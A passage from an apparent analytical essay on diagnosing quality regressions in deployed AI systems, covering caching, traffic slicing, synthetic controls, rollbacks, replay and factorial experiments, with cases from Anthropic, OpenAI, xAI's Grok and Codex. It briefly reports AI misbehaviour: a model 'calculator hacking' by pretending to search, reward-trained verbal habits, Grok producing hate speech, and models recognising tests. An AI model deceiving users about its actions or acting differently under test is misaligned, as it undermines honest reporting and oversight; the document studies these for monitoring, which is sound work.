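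**Caches** store the results of earlier calculations, so a server can reuse its work on the opening text that two requests share. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether this reuse changes replies, using 80 multi-step tasks on small open models and sending one request at a time to exclude the effects of batching. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched exactly. For one model, replies that used the cache differed from recalculated ones in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. In a separate set of maths problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

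That kind of variation is mostly noise for attribution, but it makes a complaint harder to reproduce. An engineer who resends the customer's exact request may get a different reply because the cache has changed.

A bad response stays in the conversation history and can make later responses worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted errors into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened in larger models too, but mostly not in models that reasoned before answering.

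Suppose a misrouted reply loses 20 points, and the next reply in the same conversation, from a healthy server, loses 5 because it builds on the mistake. Comparing the two gives a loss of only 15 points. The damage may also outlast a rollback, since old conversations still contain the bad replies. Analysts can avoid part of the problem by comparing whole conversations, or by excluding replies from healthy servers that follow a misrouted one.

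Users can leave or switch products. During the Claude Code problems in spring 2026, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). Suppose half of a product's requests are hard tasks with a 60% completion rate and half are easy ones with a 90% rate, for an average of 75%. If half of the people with hard tasks leave, the average rises to 80% although the product has not improved. If those people move to another of the company's models, that model's average falls, so it is no longer a good control.

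### Recording what handled each request

To estimate effects by slice, an operator has to know what produced each reply. That means saving a record with every request:

- the exact model version, and the settings it ran with
- an identifier for the full system prompt, and the list of available tools
- the version of the user's app
- the server group, type of chip and serving software
- how much of the request came from a cache
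- an identifier for the conversation

The server that produces the reply should write the record. In the Anthropic incident, a record written by the router might have listed the intended server for each request, so a misrouted request would have looked normal. The operator also needs to save these details when it serves the request, because it may be unable to reconstruct them after a complaint. Some software doesn't provide them all. Of the two serving programs in *Same Request, Different Answer*, only one reported cache use for every request.

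The particular deployment is worth recording along with the software version. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) found that the performance of one unchanged serving program differed by up to 11.7% between two deployments on a shared platform.

With such records, an analyst could compare misrouted and correctly routed Sonnet 4 requests from the same hours. A news event or a busy afternoon would affect both groups, so it would largely cancel. For the two TPU faults, Bedrock and Vertex AI could serve as controls, since neither fault reached them. Looking at Haiku 3.5 separately would help isolate the token-selection fault, because the other two faults did not affect that model. If the slices don't overlap, their results add up to the total:

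effect on the total = e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + … + eₖdₖ

Here eⱼ is the share of requests in slice j, and dⱼ is the effect within it. The formula can also be used to decide which fault to fix first. A 2-point loss on half of all requests lowers the average by 1 point, while a 20-point loss on 0.8% of requests lowers it by 0.16 points, though the second may be far worse for the people it affects.

A comparison within a slice is fair only if the change doesn't affect who enters the slice. Suppose a model update encourages longer conversations. The slice of "long conversations" will then include people who used to have short ones, and its quality may change for that reason alone. For experiments, *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes checking that the number of users who enter the slice is about the same in the groups with and without the change. An operator without an experiment can at least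 watch for sudden changes in the size of a slice, and prefer slices defined by features the update can't influence, such as chip type.

### The costs of slicing

Smaller slices contain fewer graded replies. If the appliance maker's reviewers read 2,000 random replies a day, a slice with 0.8% of the traffic provides about 16 of them. The records partly solve this, because reviewers can read more replies from a slice they suspect and then weight the results by its true share of traffic. But this works only once someone suspects a slice, and it leaves reviewers less time for the others.

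The number of comparisons grows quickly. Two models, three types of chip, four app versions and two prompts make 48 combinations. If an analyst tests each at the 5% level, chance alone will produce 2.4 false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is about 91%. Dividing the 5% by 48 lowers the risk of any false alarm to about 5%, but each test then needs roughly twice as many replies to detect the same effect. An analyst can reduce the number of extra replies needed by first testing only the slices that a known change could have reached.

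Privacy limits what Anthropic can measure within a slice. Its internal controls restrict when engineers can look at conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. During the 2025 incident, these controls protected customers but also kept engineers from reading the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. The conversations that users submit are not a random sample, so they can't represent the rest.

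Version records avoid some of this conflict, since measuring exposure doesn't require the text of a conversation. Programs can also count stray characters and broken code without showing the conversation to an employee. But judging whether advice was dangerous does require reading it, and even a record without text can reveal something about a customer if no one else uses the same set of tools. In response, Anthropic planned continuous quality tests on its live systems and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. The company's own test questions expose no customer's conversation, but they have to pass through the same routers and servers as real requests. At an exposure of 0.8%, only about one in 125 would reach the faulty servers.

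## When no unaffected comparison exists

Bedrock and Vertex AI escaped the TPU faults in Claude, but when a company gives every user a new model at once, none of its traffic on that product escapes. It then has to look elsewhere for a control series. It might use an older model, the same model through the API, another region, users who have not updated their app, or a rival's product. Whether one of these escapes the change depends on what the company changed:

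| Possible control | New model | Edited system prompt | New serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model in the same product | Escapes | Escapes if it has its own prompt | Escapes if it runs on separate servers |
| Same model through the API | Escapes only if the API keeps the old version | Escapes | Escapes if it runs on separate servers |
| Another region | Escapes only if the launch there is later | Escapes only if the edit there is later | Escapes only if the installation there is later |
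| Users with an old version of the app | Does not escape | Escapes if the prompt comes with the app | Does not escape |
| Rival's product | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

A rival's product is hard to use as a comparison, even though it looks ideal in this table and a news event or school holiday would probably change what people ask both chatbots. A company can't read its rival's conversations. It can count public complaints about the rival or send the rival's product fixed test questions, but those questions wouldn't reflect the news. The rival also updates its models. And if the company's bad update drives people with hard tasks to the rival, complaints about the rival may rise too, which would hide part of the damage.

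Users of an older model in the same product experience the same news, season and any app faults as users of the updated model, but they are a self-selected group. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes users revolting against its retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold.

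If an older model's users differed from other users by a constant amount, using that model as a control would bias the estimate little, but a new release can change which users stay on the older model. If half of the older model's replies go to devoted users, with a harmful share of 1%, and half to casual users, with a share of 0.2%, the average is 0.6%. If all the casual users move to a new model on its launch day, the older model's average rises to 1% even though the model hasn't changed. An analyst who used it as a control would then underestimate the new model's effect on the harmful share by 0.4 percentage points.

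Companies also retire older models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and says that conversations on retired models continue on newer ones, so users in the control group move into the treated group. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, some organisations can use an older model for a limited transition period if their work relies on it, but those that accept are unlikely to be typical customers.

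The API is most useful as a control for finding faults in the product around the model. When Anthropic investigated Claude Code in spring 2026, it could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected. That suggested the cause was something API customers did not share, such as the default effort or the system prompt. The API is a worse control for outside events because many of its requests come from programs. For example, a program that sorts invoices sends the same kind of request before and during a product recall.

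Another region is a useful comparison if the company launches the update there later. A neighbouring country with the same language gets much of the same news, but its residents are also likely to read complaints about the update and change how they use the product. A distant country is less exposed to those complaints but also less similar. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes the same tradeoff in economics, where neighbouring regions experience the same shocks but may also be affected by the side effects of each other's policies.

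People who have not updated their app can serve as a comparison group when the fault is in the app itself. Claude Code's caching bug ended only with version 2.1.101, so people on the previous version still had it. But frustrated users may update first, hoping for a fix. Self-selection could also bias a comparison for the lower effort setting. The new default doesn't affect people who have already chosen their own level, so they could form a control group. But Anthropic then added notices telling users they could change the setting. Most kept the default, but those with the hardest tasks were probably more likely to switch to high effort and so join the control group.

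### The goblin investigation

In all these examples, people move between groups or respond to the change. An effect can also spread inside the model during training, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was putting creatures into its metaphors. The habit did not seem especially alarming, and OpenAI did not find its cause at that point.

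The words became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports complaints that "goblin" appeared in almost every conversation. This time OpenAI divided the traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose the model's style. One option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities.

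That comparison narrowed the problem to the right slice but left two possible causes. The Nerdy prompt could have produced the goblins by itself, or training for the personality could have taught the model to use them. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Each comparison held the task fixed, so a difference in subject matter could not explain the higher scores.

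The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the samples with the prompt to those without it. Reusing a model's outputs as examples for later training can spread a habit further, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

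The parallel growth is not conclusive by itself, because some other part of training that favoured creature words everywhere would have raised both series in the same way. The evidence about the reward makes OpenAI's explanation more likely. Repeating the training without that reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report having done so.

GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Total mentions would have dropped by about 66% with no change in the model's habits if Nerdy users had begun to see goblins as rarely as everyone else. An analyst who saw that drop might have concluded that the Nerdy prompt was the whole cause.

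GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. Removing a prompt reverses the prompt's effect but does not necessarily undo what the model learned in training. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, so later goblin counts from Codex would be a poor guide to what GPT-5.5 had learned.

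### Why the other users were not a control

An analyst who suspected that the Nerdy training caused the rise might have used everyone without the personality as a control group. The invented figures below show what that comparison would find if the training had caused the rise in both groups. They match OpenAI's finding that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and two thirds of the mentions.

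| Mentions per 100,000 responses | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy users | 520 | 1,560 | 1,040, or 200% |
| Other users | 7 | 20 | 13, or 186% |

The true effect on Nerdy users is 1,040 mentions. Subtracting the other users' increase gives 1,027, which is slightly too low. But if the analyst assumes that both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the forecast for Nerdy users is 520 × 20/7, or about 1,486. The estimated effect is then 74 mentions, which is 93% too low.

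Subtracting counts instead would remove little of a real outside influence. If a popular fantasy film doubled goblin mentions everywhere, it would add 520 for Nerdy users and 7 for the others. Subtracting 7 from 520 would wrongly attribute 513 of the film's mentions to the training. The percentage method would remove the film's effect completely, but it also removes most of the training's effect when the training reaches both groups.

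Treating the other users as unaffected also leaves out the harm to them. They receive 97.5% of responses, so in this example they see about a third of the extra mentions.

### Mixing several comparison units

When no single control is similar enough, an analyst can combine several. Synthetic control chooses a weight for each comparison unit so that the weighted average follows the affected unit as closely as possible before the change. The estimate afterwards is

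effect on day t = yₜ − (w₁c₁ₜ + w₂c₂ₜ + … + wₖcₖₜ)

where yₜ is the outcome for the affected unit, cⱼₜ is the outcome for comparison unit j, and wⱼ is its weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A regression like CausalImpact's has no such limits, so it can extrapolate beyond anything seen in the controls.

Abadie illustrates the method with the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West Germany's income per person. The mix that best matched West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. Average income per person in the 1980s was $15,809 in West Germany and $15,802 in the mix, compared with $13,669 in a simple average of 16 countries. Because the weights show which countries matter, an analyst can check what else happened to them. If reunification also hurt Austria, for example, the estimated damage to West Germany is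 too small.

An AI company might see a model's harmful share hold steady at 0.5% before an update, while two older models have shares of 0.4% and 0.8%. A weighted average of the older models' shares, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equals 0.5%. After the update, the older models rise to 0.5% and 1%, perhaps because of a news event, so the weighted average rises to 0.625%. If the updated model is now at 0.9%, the estimated effect of the update is 0.275 percentage points.

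Matching one average is easy, though, and proves little. Abadie sets stricter conditions. The mix has to follow the affected unit closely over a long period, the change must not affect the comparison units, and none of them should have a large shock of its own. The affected unit also can't be too extreme. If the newest model gets the hardest questions and has a harmful share of 0.9%, no weighted average of models at 0.4% and 0.8% can reach it. Even the German mix couldn't match West Germany on everything. Its average inflation was 3.5%, compared with West Germany's 2.6%.

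A company with three or four models will struggle to meet these conditions. Its models often share training data, servers and parts of the prompt, so a change may affect most of them. Few stay available long enough to provide a long history, and with a short one the weights may fit chance movements instead of real similarities. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) offers principles for avoiding this problem. One safeguard Abadie describes is to choose the weights using the first part of the pre-period and test them on the rest.

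Having few units also limits placebo tests, which here treat each comparison unit in turn as the affected one. With three comparison models and one updated model, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

A company can sometimes get more comparison units by using words instead of models. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* estimates how often podcast speakers would have said "delve", a word early ChatGPT models favoured, if ChatGPT had not appeared. The control for each studied word is built from 100 other words with a similar history, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/101. The control excludes words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids, and also the 20 words closest in meaning to the studied word, because speakers might, for example, use "delve" in place of them. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about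 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI could do the same for "goblin", but choosing the other words would be difficult. An analyst in November 2025 would have known to exclude "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" might have seemed safe to include, but OpenAI later found that the model overused those too.

O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, propose a way to detect such affected controls. They use data from before the change to forecast each control's next value, and drop any control whose actual value is far from the forecast. In simulations where the change had affected 80% of the possible controls, this worked almost as well as knowing which ones were affected, unless the data were very noisy. In that case, averaging over several time points restored much of the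 performance.

The method assumes that nothing else disturbed the controls at the time of the update. If a news event occurs on the same day, the controls that respond to the news will deviate from their forecasts, and the test will discard them even though the analyst needs them. The test could also miss a habit that spreads slowly through training. Averaging over a longer period would help catch it, but would also give outside events more time to interfere.

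### What an analyst can still check

If every available control is imperfect, it helps to use several with different flaws. Suppose a model update seems to raise the harmful share by 1.4 points compared with an older model, 1.7 compared with another region and 1.9 compared with a rival. People switching to the older model could distort the first estimate but would not explain the second. Agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence if the controls share a flaw. For example, comparisons with three models trained on the same goblin-filled examples could give similar but wrong estimates.

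If the update also made the controls worse, the estimate would understate the harm, so a clear increase is still good evidence of harm. An update that made the controls look better is a greater worry because the estimate would then overstate the harm. This could happen if, perhaps, the update drew people with difficult questions away from the older model. Dropping one control at a time can show whether the result depends heavily on any of them.

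An analyst can also look at outcomes that the suspected change should not affect. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so mentions of frogs could help test the goblin explanation. If they had also risen by 175%, the cause might simply have been that people were asking more about animals and fairy tales. This choice also needs care. Pigeons would have been a bad test because the suspected change probably affected mentions of them too.

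For the appliance maker, one such outcome is the topic of each customer's first message, which the customer writes before seeing any reply in that conversation. If questions about repairs double on the day of the model update, the update probably didn't cause the increase, and some of the rise in harmful replies may have another cause. The check works best for new customers, because returning ones may have learned what the chatbot does well.

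Even when an analyst can't rule out another influence, they can calculate how large it would have to be. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee give a limit for the error from affected controls:

error ≤ number of controls × largest weight × largest effect on any control

In the example with two older models, this is 2 × 0.75, or 1.5 times the largest effect. The estimate of 0.275 points could therefore have the wrong sign only if the update had changed the harmful share of one of the older models by more than about 0.18 points. When the weights are positive and add up to 1, the error can't exceed the largest effect, so the update would need to have lowered the harmful share of one of the older models by at least 0.275 points. The analyst can then ask whether an update to one model could plausibly have made another that much safer.

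The same reasoning works for an outside event. Before the appliance maker's changes, only replies to repair questions were harmful, at a rate of 2%. At that rate, the overall harmful share would have reached only 2% even if every question had been about repairs, so a change in topics cannot by itself explain a rise to 2.5%. If a recall had doubled repair questions to half of all traffic, the harmful share of repair replies would still have had to rise from 2% to 5%. That could happen without any fault in the update if customers began asking about more dangerous repairs, so reviewers should look at the questions as well as the replies.

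A similar limit applies to the first rise in goblin mentions. If half of the original mentions were replies to users who had brought up goblins, users would have had to bring them up 350% more often to produce an overall rise of 175%. OpenAI could test this explanation by counting mentions of goblins in its users' messages.

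## Experiments that separate the candidates

If an operator can't find traffic that a change didn't reach, it can create some by withdrawing the change, keeping it from some users, or running the old version on the same questions. It can then measure what happens without the change instead of forecasting it.

### Undoing a change

A rollback is the simplest of these experiments. The appliance maker withdraws the manual-search tool, keeps the new prompt and the new model, and measures the share of harmful replies. If the tool caused nearly all of the rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, reviewers who read 2,000 of the next day's replies should find about 10 harmful ones instead of 50.

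The test assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. Companies in a crisis often break this assumption, as OpenAI did when it edited GPT-4o's prompt the night before its rollback. Rollbacks can also look effective because companies make them on bad days. Suppose no change did any harm, and the appliance maker rolls something back whenever reviewers find 17 or more harmful replies in a day, compared with the usual 10. Chance alone would produce such a day about ten times a year. The next day's count would nearly always be lower, so the rollback would appear to have worked.

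Switching versions back and forth, known as a switchback experiment, gives much stronger evidence. The company might divide two weeks into seven pairs of days and toss a coin for each pair to decide which day has the tool. If the tool made no difference, the chance of the harmful share being higher on the tool day in all seven pairs would be about 1 in 128. The method also works where two groups running side by side would share servers and slow each other down, because every customer has the same version at any given moment.

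A switchback requires effects that start and stop quickly. Suppose the tool adds 2 points of harm, the company turns it on every other day, and a quarter of each day's replies continue conversations from the day before. If the harm depends on whether the tool was on when the conversation began, the tool affects 75% of replies on days when it is on and 25% on days when it is off. The estimated effect is 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1 point, half the true effect. The company could exclude conversations that cross a switch, but it would learn less about long conversations.

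Some effects last much longer than a day. A chatbot that saves notes about its customers may keep using notes it wrote under the faulty version, so the company has to restore the data as well as the software.

### Removing one instruction at a time

Engineers can also test the parts of a change separately. To ablate a prompt, they delete one line at a time and measure the harm rate on the same requests, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. A 40-line prompt needs 40 such comparisons. If only one line causes the harm, engineers can find it in about six rounds by deleting half of the remaining candidate lines each time.

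Deleting prompt lines one at a time fails to identify the cause when two lines produce the same harm. Suppose either line alone raises the harm rate to 4%, and both together also give 4%. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so the rate stays at 4% and an engineer would wrongly conclude that neither is harmful. Adding each line separately to a harmless prompt would show that both raise the rate.

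The test requests also have to trigger the fault. If an instruction does harm only when the chatbot replies to extremists, testing it with questions about cooking would not reveal the harm.

### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to investigate a fault of roughly that kind in July 2025. Its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated code upstream of Grok, and this unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

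The old instructions had all returned in one update, so a time series could at best have identified that update, not the harmful lines within it. xAI ran several ablations to find those lines and blamed three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt even if that offended people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and language of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

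This is plausible, but xAI's statement doesn't include harm rates, the number of test runs, or a list of the lines xAI ruled out. We can't tell whether each of the three lines was harmful alone or only in combination.

Another candidate was xAI's edit to Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed this permission from Grok 3's prompt after the incident, but Grok 4's prompt still contained it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI could have separated the effects of the edit from those of the old instructions by testing Grok with each alone, with both and with neither, but it mentioned no such test in its statement.

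Some critics rejected xAI's account more broadly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls it a flimsy excuse and traces the problem to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into the model. That could be true even if the update caused the outburst, since those efforts could explain why xAI wrote such instructions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified". According to KnowTechie, Johnston pointed to cases in which Grok began the hateful content without provocation. This is a good objection to Musk's claim that Grok had been too compliant with users, but a weaker one to the claim that the update was responsible, because an instruction to be blunt could also produce harmful replies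 in an innocent thread.

Grok's recovery can't show which change caused the harm, because xAI both removed the old code and reorganised the whole system. Some of the damage also outlasted the fix. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. An analyst who counted uses of that word after the rollback might have concluded that the old instructions were still active.

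### Replaying recorded requests

The most realistic test requests are those users have already sent. The appliance maker could replay last week's questions through the old and new models, with the same prompt and tool, without showing customers the replies. A product recall can't bias the comparison because both models get identical questions. The company could test the prompt edit the same way, holding the model fixed.

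OpenAI's simulated deployments are replays of this kind, in which a new model continues conversations from an older one. Williams and colleagues evaluated them on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using an AI judge to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the prediction might be 15 or 6.7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

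The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The same model on the same conversations should misbehave at the same rate, so any gap beyond chance comes from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

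An operator hunting for a guilty change should run this check first, because a setup that hides the fault would clear every candidate.

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. An analyst with only a before-and-after series would struggle to distinguish it from the effect of a new model.

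Replay is harder when the assistant uses tools. The appliance maker's conversations from before Wednesday contain no results from the manual search, because the company had not yet added that tool. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which a new model or prompt receives the tool results recorded in the original session. This works only while the new version makes the same requests as the old one. Live tools can handle any request, but their results may have changed since the original session, and an untested agent could delete real files.

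Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools, then showed a judge pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

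Replay also requires the old version to be available. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, warns that models hosted by another company drift, so rerunning the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. One of its replay modes returns the model's recorded responses instead of requesting new ones, so an engineer can test a change in the surrounding software without variation from the model.

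Some faults appear only in live use. A replay on test servers can't reveal a routing error outside those servers, and a replay that stops after one reply doesn't show how users react to it. OpenAI also can't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, but replay seems to avoid most of this. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of standard tests.

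### Keeping some users on the old version

A company has to run both versions on real traffic to catch faults that appear only in live use. One way is a canary, a small group that gets the new version first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a new prompt for 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling it back if quality falls. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests about 10%, because a version that does well on a test set can still fail on unusual real documents.

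If the canary group receives 10% of traffic, the appliance maker's reviewers would grade about 400 of the group's replies in 48 hours. At the normal harm rate of 0.5%, about 2 would be harmful. A rise to 2.5% would produce about 10, which is a clear warning. But if the change only doubled the rate to 1%, reviewers would find about 4, and they would find 4 or more about one time in seven even if the rate hadn't changed.

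In a holdback, the company moves most customers to the new version but keeps a randomly chosen group on the old one, perhaps for several weeks. It should assign versions by customer, not by request, so that nobody changes version in the middle of a conversation. The company has to pay to keep both versions running. The comparison assumes that one group's version doesn't affect the other group. If customers with the worse version leave, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

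Withholding all three of the appliance maker's changes from the same group of customers would measure only their joint effect. To separate the effects, the company needs to choose the customers who miss each change independently and at random. If it withholds each change from 10% of customers, 72.9% get all three and 8.1% miss only the tool. Comparing those two groups gives the effect of the tool with the other changes in place.

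A company that wants everyone on the new version eventually can randomise the order of the rollout instead. For example, it could divide its customers into six regions, give the tool to one region a day in random order, and draw a separate random order for the prompt edit. Early and late regions would then differ only by chance. Gandalf also compares places that receive an update at different times, but Azure updates quiet regions before busy ones, so its early and late regions differ systematically.

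Six regions can receive the tool in 720 possible orders. The analyst can calculate the apparent effect under each order, and if the actual order gives the largest effect, the p-value is 1/720. The method works badly when harm takes several days to appear, because by then most regions have the tool, and after the sixth day none remains for comparison.

### When the experiment itself can do harm

Live experiments expose some people to a version that may harm them. This is often defensible before there is evidence of a problem, because nobody knows which version is better, a state medical researchers call equipoise. Once the appliance maker has good evidence that its tool raises the harmful share from 0.5% to 2.5%, it can expect about 20 extra harmful replies for every 1,000 sent with the tool. Keeping customers on that version for another week to get a more precise estimate would be hard to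 justify, especially if the company could replay old questions instead.

Whether to experiment on live users depends on the severity of the harm as well as its frequency. A company may reasonably accept a week of slightly slower replies to find the cause of a delay. If the AI is giving dangerous advice about microwave ovens, the company should withdraw the suspect changes first and investigate offline.

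If the company does need a live test, it should decide in advance how many harmful replies would end the test, and tell customers that they may receive different versions. It should also exclude the most dangerous subjects, such as gas leaks, although the result will then not cover them. Keeping some customers on an old version can also be unsafe, because they would still have any dangerous fault that the update repaired.

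### Three changes in eight combinations

Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, a design that statisticians call a full factorial experiment. Suppose the appliance maker replays the same questions through all eight and finds these harmful shares:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, no tool | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| New prompt, no tool | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Old prompt, with tool | 0.9% | 1.0% |
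| New prompt, with tool | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The main effect of a change is the average share in the four versions with it minus the average in the four versions without it. For the tool, this is

(0.9 + 1.0 + 2.4 + 2.5)/4 − (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 1.70 − 0.55 = 1.15 points

The interaction between the prompt edit and the tool is

with the old model: 2.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 points

with the new model: 2.5 − 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.5 points

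The interaction is larger than the tool's main effect. The tool adds 0.4 percentage points to the harmful share with the old prompt and 1.9 with the new one, so its main effect is the average, 1.15. Without the tool, the new prompt doesn't raise the harmful share. The model update adds 0.1 points whatever the prompt and tool, though an engineer might have blamed it because it came last. Removing the tool from the current version would lower the harmful share from 2.5% to 0.6%, while restoring the old prompt would lower it to 1%.

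Each reply contributes to the estimates for all three changes, so the design uses reviewers' time well. With 1,750 questions there are 14,000 replies, a week's work at the appliance maker. If the replies vary independently, the 95% interval for the tool's main effect runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 points. The interval for the interaction, from about 0.8 to 2.2, is twice as wide. Narrowing it to the width of the main effect's interval would take four times as many replies.

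The company could halve the work by testing only four versions, three with a single change each and one with all three changes. But if the changes interact, the company could blame the wrong one. The two versions with the new model would average 1.55%, and the two with the old model 0.7%. The model would appear to add 0.85 percentage points instead of 0.1, because one of the versions with the new model also has the harmful combination of prompt and tool.

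Testing every combination of three changes requires eight versions. If the changes are to prompts or settings, the company can make all eight by reconfiguring existing software, but if they are training ingredients inside one model update, it would need to train eight models. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two models made from the same recipe can behave differently. Training three copies of each version to measure that variation would take 24 runs. Companies can test ingredients more cheaply on small models, but a behavior that appears in a large model may not appear in a small one.

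### The Codex investigation

In October 2025, OpenAI had far more than three candidates to consider. Users of Codex, its programming agent, had increasingly complained of worse performance since around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI's usage and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated.

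To simplify later comparisons, the team first reduced the ways requests could differ. It moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off. Sixty such switches have about a billion billion possible combinations, far too many to test. But each removal is also a change, and if a fault disappears when 60 flags are removed together, the team can't tell which one caused it.

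To find possible causes, OpenAI trained models to relate hourly user retention (whether people keep using the product) to features of users' requests. These features included the AI model, client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription. A correlation doesn't prove that a feature drove people away. For example, older hardware might serve more requests at busy times. OpenAI therefore also tested each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and the retention models partly supported this finding, so OpenAI stopped using those machines.

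Other tests ruled out several candidates. The team tested every client version from 0.40 onwards, and the only difference Tibo reports is that version 0.45 performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. The team also tested web search and two months of prompt changes, and found that neither had contributed to a decline. A program between Codex and the model was adding two extra line breaks to each request, but the team concluded that they made no difference.

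The investigation did find several small problems. When a conversation nears the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions per session rose. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model also sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could cause problems if something interrupted the model between the two steps.

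The team found no conclusive large cause. It attributed the complaints to smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, including the growing use of compaction. That explanation is reasonable given the evidence, but Tibo doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed, so we don't know whether together they account for the complaints. Compaction's effect would also have been hard to detect with a method that looks for a jump on a release date, because its use grew gradually.

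### A fault that appeared only on some computers

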